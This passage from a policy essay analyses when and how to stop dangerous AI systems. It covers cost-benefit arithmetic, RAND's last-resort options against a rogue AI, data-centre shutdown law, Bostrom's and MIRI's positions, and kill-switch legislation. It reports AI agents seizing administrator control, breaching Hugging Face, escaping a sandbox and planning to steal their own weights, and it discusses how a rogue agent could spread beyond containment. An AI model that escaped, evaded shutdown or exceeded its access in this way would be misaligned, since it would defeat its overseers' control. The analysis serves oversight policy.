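| 7 July: keep the tests off for another week | $2.5 million | $50 million | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| After the breach: pause training for two weeks | $350 million | $7 billion | 5% | 25% | 1% |

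The case for keeping the tests off on 7 July is strong. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. The responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but had little evidence that the agents would not find others. A 25% chance of further trouble would have been a reasonable estimate at the time, so another week's delay was probably worthwhile even if the harm was only a fifth as large as assumed.

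The decision on 27 June is less clear-cut. The agents were already doing things nobody had asked them to do, and a 10% chance of serious harm seems a modest estimate. But if the likely harm was only $10 million, the on-call staff could have defended letting the test run. They could also have stopped it for a day to find out more. At the same daily rate, that would have cost about $360,000, and the break-even probability would have been under 4% even for a $10 million harm, provided a day was long enough to find and fix the problem.

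The fear of another breach like the one involving Hugging Face can't justify the training pause. Under these assumptions, the pause cost $350 million, seven times the $50 million in harm that such a breach would do. Even at $5 million a day, it would have cost $70 million, still more than it could save. To justify the pause, OpenAI needed to believe that its next models might do much greater damage, or that the security work would also protect many later training runs.

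Astra's abilities make the first of these beliefs credible, but they don't establish a probability. If the chance of a $7 billion disaster during the unprotected period was 1%, the pause cost five times the harm it could be expected to prevent in that period. If the chance was 10%, the pause could be expected to prevent harm worth twice its cost. Someone who accepts the 1% figure could still support the pause by counting its later benefits. The September escape is mixed evidence for those benefits, because the improved monitors caught the agent quickly but the improved sandbox did not hold it.

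## Stopping the internet, the power supply or AI development

The widest emergency brakes would shut down systems that whole countries depend on, such as the internet or the power supply. An AI system might one day be dangerous enough to justify that, but if it had already spread around the world, even these brakes might prevent little of the harm or add to it.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that could in principle reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread globally or soon will, and that officials have already judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He therefore considers only what would work against a real threat, not how to handle a doubtful alarm.

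One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer thinks this makes sense only if four things are true. The pulse has to damage enough of the equipment the AI needs, and the United States has to have enough suitable weapons. The attack has to hurt the AI more than it hurts people's efforts to survive. Other nuclear powers must not mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

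He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, large computing sites may be especially well shielded, and nobody can learn how well the attack would work without trying it. Affecting the whole world would probably take hundreds of explosions. The pulse might damage power grids more than computers, which could cut off the AI's electricity but would also cut off power to hospitals and water systems. If responders know which data centres the AI is using, cutting off their power would do far less damage.

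The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic between networks, or physically disconnect the networks. For this to work, the United States would have to gain control of many organisations at once, many of them abroad, and the AI would have to be unable to find another route. Vermeer doubts that either condition would be met. Engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of its parts, and some of the systems a government might target exist mainly to help people find websites, so a capable AI could perhaps do without them. Physical disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and would probably only slow the traffic.

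Meanwhile, people would lose much of what they use to run finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Somebody would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the rogue system and delete it. Both would have to break into computers at least as well as their opponent and adapt as quickly. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that the limits this requires might make it lose. Its one clear advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power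 from scattered devices.

These tools would damage infrastructure less than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they could leave people with a second AI out of control. A kill switch inside the vermin would help, but the rogue system might find and use it. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though he calls them highly speculative.

He also considers using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the later steps would take away the networks a hunter needs to reach its target and the data centres it runs on.

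### Hurting the AI more than the response

Vermeer's third condition for the pulse is that it must reduce the AI's ability to threaten people by more than it reduces people's ability to keep responding. The same condition applies to any brake that also weakens the people using it. A simple model shows why destroying most of the AI's resources might not be enough. It assumes that the two sides start with equal capability and that people's chance of regaining control equals their share of the combined total.

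| Share of people's capability destroyed | Share of the AI's capability destroyed | People's chance of regaining control |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 67% |

In the second row, the attack destroys four-fifths of the AI's capability and still makes defeat more likely. In the break-even formula, e is about −0.33, so the attack could never be worthwhile. The speed of recovery also matters, because an AI that could restore itself from backups within a day would gain from an attack that left people without electricity for months.

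Passing the test does not by itself justify the attack, because the test ignores the people the attack would kill. In the last row, the attack lowers the chance of defeat from 50% to 33%. If defeat meant the death of all eight billion people, the attack would reduce expected deaths only if it killed fewer than two billion.

### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has also rehearsed such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run had between 11 and 14 players, who took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

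In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

The players first struggled to decide whom to blame. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had escaped, they would want China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

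Fear of further attacks made players more willing to accept disruptive measures. But in every run they questioned whether the government could shut down so many machines, and asked how it could stop the riskiest ones without stopping them all. They had to consider emergency measures without knowing C, and wanted estimates of what those measures would do to the economy and society. In two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into many products.

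Once the players knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Every group wanted to cooperate with China and thought a private channel for this should be in place before an emergency.

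The exercises are better evidence about what officials would ask for than about what would work. RAND had written the second round in advance, so the players' first decisions could not change what happened in it. That round also told the players the cause, which removed the hardest uncertainty. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises, so its negative assessment of existing tools is not fully independent of his own paper.

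### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Cutting the power to a data centre would do much less damage than any of RAND's last resorts. Colgan and colleagues make it the last of their six proposed steps, but they conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not cover disconnecting an industrial site urgently, or a program in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

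In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the law. Colgan and colleagues therefore concentrate on moderately dangerous systems that run on identifiable computers but that their developers fail to switch off, such as an agent that runs in a rented data centre and extorts "consulting fees". The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have compromised the firm's controls, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control.

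Cutting the power helps in such a case only if it happens before the agent establishes itself somewhere else. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of doing so each hour. If the power goes off after six hours, there is a 74% chance that the agent is still confined to the site. If the cut has to wait three days for a court order, the chance is about 2%. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so the sites the agent could move to are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those needed for training.

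Backup generators can keep an AI running even after a prompt order to cut its power. On 22 July 2026 a power line in northern Virginia failed, and nearby data centres using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid and switched to backup generation. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, records similar events of about 1,500 megawatts each in July 2024 and February 2025. Most data centre customers want this response, but it would also happen if an official had the grid connection cut to stop an AI. In the example above, if the grid power went off after six hours and generators kept the site running for another two days, the chance that the agent was still confined would fall from 74% to 6%.

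The July event also showed how disconnecting data centres can affect other electricity users. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. Demand across PJM's system fell by nearly 4%. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, without significant harm to reliability. A government that cut off many more sites at once without warning the grid operator might do more harm.

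A useful order would therefore have to cover the generators as well as the grid connection. It should preferably cut the network connections first, so that the agent cannot copy itself elsewhere while the generators' fuel runs out. This is harder if several companies own the connections.

### Growth against extinction

Vermeer argues at the end of the paper that if nobody can effectively stop such a system, people must make sure they never face one. Some would do that by halting the development of more capable AI. The world would then lose everything that AI would have contributed, including new medicines.

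The economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024). He assumes that in each year advanced AI is used, consumption grows at a rate g, but the AI also has a probability δ of ending humanity. Society chooses the number of years, T, to use it. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

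To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. American estimates put it at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He calls this ratio v. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g.

If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should continue. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while they value their lives as much as before. Society should stop when v reaches g / δ, which is 10 here.

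How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. Jones chose the 7 so that v is 6 today. v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth that takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%. The table compares this with Jones's results for other values of γ.

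| Curvature, γ | Years of AI use if the risk is 1% a year | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI use if the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With γ = 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. Most people would probably find that absurd, which is a reason to doubt that γ is so low. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, so society should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. At a risk of 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% of consumption and society should stop immediately, whatever γ is.

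Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. In this version of the model, with γ = 2, a false trip does much less harm than a missed trip. If the risk is 1% a year, stopping immediately forgoes an improvement in expected wellbeing of only 1.4%. If society runs the AI for 4.5 years and the risk turns out to be 5% a year, it loses 15%.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth and might reasonably choose to stop later. With γ = 2 and a risk of 2% a year, an average American would stop at once, but somebody who consumes half as much would want to continue for about five years. A halt negotiated by rich countries could therefore do the most harm to people who would not have chosen it.

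Jones found an important exception to the caution that comes with a higher γ. If AI leads to medicines that greatly extend people's lives, the benefit is measured in years of life, like the loss from extinction, and does not shrink as people get richer. He concludes that large risks can then be acceptable, even to a society that cares deeply about the future.

### Bostrom's case for speed, followed by a pause

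The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He finds that if only the interests of people who already exist are considered, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

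If people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, then developing it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. But a plan can raise average life expectancy and still be terrible. One that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would raise it slightly. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many, and for future years counting less than present ones.

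His argument allows for a pause. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course in many of his models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

A rough calculation suggests when such a pause is worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save everyone then alive. A year's delay leaves 0.75% fewer people to save, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 20% to below 19.4%. That reduction is easy to achieve if researchers are learning quickly, and they probably learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The pause should end when another year of work would reduce the risk by less than about 0.6 percentage points.

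The case for delaying AI is much stronger if future generations count. If humanity might survive for a million years, a one-year delay is a very small loss by comparison, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify it. Bostrom says in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this perspective for later work, and that anyone deciding which timing is best overall would have to consider it.

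Critics fear that readers will forget the qualification. The mathematician Olle Häggström regards *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). A commenter in the paper's online discussion predicts that people will quote its calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. The reply there is that concern for existing people may be one part of a sound ethical view, so working out what that part implies is worthwhile. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a government a reason to act on that part alone.

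### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, reach the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, rather than writing its goals as programmers write ordinary software. The system may end up with goals that produce that behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to take control of resources that people need, and people would not get a second try if it succeeded.

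If they are right, nobody can rely on a kill switch for the finished system, and the last good time to stop is before anyone builds it. Vermeer's assessment supports this part of the argument, though it does not show that such a system is likely. A company that stops alone would mostly let its competitors take the lead, so MIRI's researchers have proposed an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and let inspectors monitor large stocks of AI chips.

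They also doubt that companies will stop themselves. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the book's website, points out that data centres make money for their owners. It also argues that companies found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw an AI system planning to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a model). OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are evidence that companies will sometimes stop themselves, though the first came only after the Hugging Face breach.

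Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). This is true of everyone now alive but not of humanity, which has so far survived the death of every generation. The two sides therefore disagree partly about ethics. They also disagree about the odds, since someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would oppose building it even if they shared Bostrom's ethics.

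Other critics accept the danger but doubt that a halt would hold. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a better training method, and as methods improve, developers may need fewer chips to build a dangerous system. If careful developers obey the halt and reckless ones evade it, the halt could increase the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a halt, 2% with one that holds, and 15% with one that somebody secretly breaks. The halt then reduces the risk only if the chance of a secret breach is below about 62%.

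Supporters of a halt can respond that an agreement does not have to be perfect, and that inspectors can start with the very few companies able to make the most advanced chips. This helps most while training still needs enormous numbers of those chips, so waiting for clearer evidence of danger may make a halt harder to enforce, even if it also makes one easier to justify.

Other critics worry that if companies keep making chips during a halt, they could train much larger models within months of its end, leaving less time to notice problems along the way. An agreement that also limited the stock of chips would reduce this danger, but it would be more disruptive, because the same chips run AI systems that people already use. An authority strong enough to inspect every large data centre could also abuse its power or favour its own country's companies.

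Extinction is irreversible, which strengthens the case for some delay, as irreversibility did for the wetland. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if some of its harm is irreversible. But a halt without safety research would postpone the benefits of AI without reducing the danger.

Governments would also have to agree on what would end the halt, preferably before it began. Japan did not settle this when it closed its reactors. For AI, the condition might be that independent researchers can reliably detect when a model is hiding its goals. If nobody can yet describe a test for this, the halt has no clear end point, and its supporters should estimate the losses from it over decades instead of years.

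## Who may order a stop and who pays for it

The people who can stop an AI system rarely bear all the losses from stopping it or from letting it run, so a decision that suits them can be bad for everyone else. In 2026 politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London debated whether governments should be able to order a stop when a developer won't stop its own system. But officials have their own incentives, which don't always lead to better decisions.

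### Why a developer may stop too late

Suppose a developer rents its model to many businesses, including the payments firm. Stopping the model for a day would cost the developer $20 million in revenue and its customers another $80 million. If the threat is real, leaving the model running would cause $2 billion of harm, but the developer would bear only $100 million of that, in damages and lost business. The table gives the losses in millions of dollars.

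| Choice | Developer's loss if the threat is real | Everyone's loss if the threat is real | Developer's loss if it is not | Everyone's loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Keep it running | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the threat has a 10% chance of being real, the developer expects to lose $10 million by keeping the model running, half of what a stop would cost it. Everyone together expects to lose $200 million, twice the cost of a stop. The developer's break-even probability is 20%, while society's is 5%. In general,

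developer's break-even = society's break-even × (developer's share of the cost / developer's share of the preventable harm).

Here the developer bears 20% of the cost of stopping and 5% of the harm from not stopping, so its threshold for stopping is four times too high. A developer that bore 5% of both would make the same choice as society, even if it ignored the cost and harm to everyone else. The mismatch gets worse in a very large disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A developer worth $50 billion bears at most a tenth of a $500 billion catastrophe.

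Michael Vermeer, who assessed global last resorts for RAND, thinks companies would hesitate to use even a simple kill switch because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes him as saying that "the incentives are just not aligned." That is one expert's opinion, and measurements are scarce. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. But such collections leave out systems stopped before they did any harm, and the figure doesn't show that money was the reason the others kept running. OpenAI's decision to let a test run in June 2026 fits Vermeer's view, though its staff may have misjudged the danger. The company's later pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop at its own expense.

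Supporters of compulsory shutdown switches argue that the switches are also good for business, since customers will trust a system that somebody can stop. That gives a developer a reason to build a switch and advertise it, but much less reason to use it when an alarm may be false.

### Why an official may stop too readily, or too late

An official who orders a stop may lose a job or an election, but loses no revenue. Suppose the official judges each outcome by the blame it would bring. A stop brings the same blame whether or not the threat was real, because nobody sees the disaster it prevented.

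| Situation | Blame for stopping | Blame for a disaster after doing nothing | Probability above which the official orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop costs millions of people a little each | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| A stop delays wages the same afternoon | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| A stop delays wages, and the disaster would probably come after the official leaves office | 30 | 40 | 75% |

If society's break-even probability is 5% in all three rows, the official stops the system too readily in the first row and too late in the other two.

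The closure of European airspace in 2010 seems to fit the first row. Aviation authorities bore none of the airlines' losses, and a crash would have been a public disaster. The nickel market seems closer to the second. The London Metal Exchange's managers would have faced angry traders as soon as they suspended trading, and they waited overnight while the price doubled. Both cases have other explanations, since the aviation authorities had no agreed safe limit for ash and the exchange attributed the price rise to the war in Ukraine. The two cases make the theory plausible, but they don't establish how often it holds.

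Giving more people the power to stop a system doesn't guarantee anybody will use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders had no revenue to lose by stopping the escalator, but Perez recounts that they passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

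Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button because the danger is easy to see and a needless stop is usually harmless, though it can injure people on the steps. A switch that stops payments for two million businesses needs tighter control, but then somebody has to reach the few people who are allowed to use it.

### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop their models, cut off users, and suspend particular accounts. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order developers to act.

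The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An interviewee in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach that threshold. The larger payments firm earns almost $9 billion a year in fees and might reach it if a court decided that this income came from the model. A developer that keeps its model entirely to itself may not have to comply, however dangerous the model is.

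The Secretary can issue an order after a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
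- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary can therefore issue some orders without ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Taken literally, the last item could cover seven payment agents that follow a thief's instructions and lose a few thousand dollars. But if a model obeys a criminal without evading its controls, the Secretary may have to wait until people have died or the damage has reached $100 million.

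*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but the bill might not cover either. Officials feared misuse of Anthropic's models, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses, so the Secretary would probably have had no covered incident to act on. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill excludes testing. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test. Lawmakers could settle the question by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its controlled environment.

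### Where the bill weighs the cost of a stop

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This should prevent the Secretary from shutting down a whole model over one stray payment, but it doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm the stop would cause. Suppose two models pose the same threat, but one writes advertisements and the other controls hospital pumps. The incidents are equal in nature and immediacy, but stopping the second model could kill people.

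| Stage | What the bill requires about costs |
|---|---|
| Defining which companies and systems it covers | The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses |
| Writing rules on shutdown ability | The Secretary must consider whether measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a move to backups or earlier versions |
| Ordering a stop | The action must be proportionate to the incident, with no separate duty to consider infrastructure |
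| Carrying out the order | The company must, where practicable, tell operators and users how the stop might affect them |
| Reporting to Congress | The Secretary must describe the incident and the action, but not the losses from the stop |

Officials must therefore consider critical infrastructure when they write the rules, months before an emergency, but not when they use them. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but need not consult the departments responsible for health, energy or banking.

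Lawmakers could require each company to prepare a one-page cost sheet in advance, which officials would have time to read even while an AI system is attacking something. That would answer supporters who might say that officials have no time for an economic study during an attack. Lawmakers could also repeat the infrastructure clause in the section on emergency orders.

### Appeals and fines

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request left undecided after that counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

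A good reason to keep a stop order in force during an appeal is that a rogue agent could escape in the meantime. If it has a 5% chance of establishing itself elsewhere each hour, the chance that it is still confined after a week is less than one in 5,000. But the official who reconsiders the order is the one who issued it, and a mistaken stop can also do great damage in a week. On the payments firm's cost sheet, a one-day stop costs $60 million and a one-week stop costs almost $1.6 billion.

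The bill currently sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting. It could keep the order in force but require an independent judge to review it within a day. It could also make the order lapse unless the Secretary renewed it and gave reasons.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine would far exceed those earnings. A company that earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably deter such a company more.

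### California and the other American proposals

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI safety on 18 September 2026. It revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In the order, Newsom asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

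The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain its system.

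That condition leaves the first decision to the people who know the system best, but they also have a reason to wait. It could cause delay, because a company might not refuse outright. OpenAI's on-call staff in June, for example, believed they did not need to stop the test. A deadline would help. A company that had neither stopped the system nor shown the alarm to be false within, say, an hour would count as having refused.

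Officials also need evidence that doesn't come only from the developer. California's experts would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still too slow to guide most emergency stops. They also suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. A staff member at the research group METR told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

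These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and kill switch legislation from Representative Kean. Perez wrote in October that Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

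### Why Britain rejected a shutdown power

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government an emergency power to shut down data centres that threaten national security. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that he called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that might reach critical infrastructure.

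The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others developed similar ones.

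That reason is convincing for a model that attackers can use from any country, but much less so for an agent running in a data centre outside London, where cutting its connection might prevent most of the harm. Vermeer makes a similar distinction in Hall's article, calling a worldwide stop almost impossible but a local one "probably technically trivial". A better objection to the amendment is that a data centre also serves customers who have nothing to do with the threat, so officials should first try to disconnect only the computers involved.

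Because Britain depends on foreign models, it can also lose access to them through another country's decision. In June, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and a British power to shut down models could not have restored them. American officials have little reason to count British customers' losses, so Britain may need fallbacks more than it needs another shutdown power.

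The government has since sought other powers over AI developers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the government could inspect and test companies anywhere in the world and sanction those that refuse. She objects that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine the clause, and that regulation already delays access to new models. She cites research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures don't show how many more delays the clause would cause. Inspections might also give officials the evidence to order a narrower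 stop.

### How other laws word the power to halt

The halting rule in the European Union's AI Act is about design and refers to "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or who is accountable if nobody does. South Korea's rule, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, is about the "emergency shutdown" of a whole service more than a button on a product.

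Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. In incidents where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was usually legal or institutional authority for economic, social and informational harms, and the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A law that lets officials order a stop will therefore do little about agents unless it also makes companies build switches that work. Perez would require a working switch at every point where somebody could halt an agent, and let authorities give orders to infrastructure owners as well as developers.

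### Misuse and secrecy

A government could use a kill switch to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. But governments already have less precise tools. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A dedicated law could allow officials to order a stop only in defined emergencies and give companies a clear way to appeal.

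The AI Kill Switch Act provides only part of that protection, because it defines loss of control very broadly and requires the Secretary to consult other officials but not to get their agreement. Requiring two agencies to agree before any stop would reduce misuse, but it would also cause more failures to stop dangerous systems, as happens when a safety shutdown requires two sensors to agree. Instead, one official could have the power to stop a system for a day but need an independent body's consent to stop it for longer.

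The design of the switch also affects who can misuse it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. A rogue system could not keep those chips running by blocking a shutdown order, but an attacker who blocked the messages could halt every AI service that used the chips. Lost messages would also cause accidental stops. If one message in a million failed to arrive, a chip would stop about once every two years. Waiting for three missed messages would prevent most of these accidental stops but make a deliberate stop slightly slower.

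Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. The Act would exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. That exemption is too broad, even if, as its defenders can argue, details of a security flaw would help attackers and companies will report less if competitors can read their reports. The government could publish the type of threat, the expected cost of the stop and the conditions for ending it, and show the technical evidence to judges and independent experts. It could release more once the company has repaired the flaw.

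### Should customers receive compensation?

Customers would bear much of the cost of a stop order through no fault of their own. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about business continuity soon after the bill appeared, but the bill does not provide for compensation. Compensating customers would spread the cost of protecting the public more fairly and force officials to take that cost seriously.

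An agency worried about its budget might then order a stop too late. A separate fund could avoid this. If the payments firm needed one $200 million weekend stop every eight years, a levy of $12.50 a year on each of its two million customers would cover the losses. Developers could pay the levy instead, since their systems create the risk.

Another objection is that customers who expect compensation won't maintain backups. The fund could cover only part of each loss and pay more to customers who had tested a backup. In bird flu outbreaks, the American government similarly pays farmers for birds it orders them to kill, but not for birds that have already died, so a farmer gains by reporting an outbreak early.

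Customers should be compensated for losses from a stop whether or not the alarm was false. If the government paid only for false alarms, officials would have a reason to insist that every threat was real. A fund could pay customers promptly and recover the money from the developer if its carelessness caused the threat.

### Liability for stopping and for failing to stop

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. If such cases succeed, developers will be liable for more of the harm caused by not stopping their systems. This should make them stop sooner, but it could also make them too quick to stop.

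Suppose courts made the developer in the earlier example pay for the whole $2 billion of harm. A stop would still cost the developer only $20 million, because its customers would bear the other $80 million. Its break-even probability would fall from 20% to 1%, well below society's 5%. If the developer also had to compensate its customers for their losses from a stop, its break-even probability would be 5%.

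If a developer must pay for every needless stop, an engineer who fears a lawsuit may hesitate when the threat is real. To reduce this risk, the company could owe customers a fixed payment for each hour of lost service, without anyone having to prove a mistake. The engineer would not be personally liable if she followed a written rule in good faith. Courts could award further damages only for reckless or malicious stops, judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

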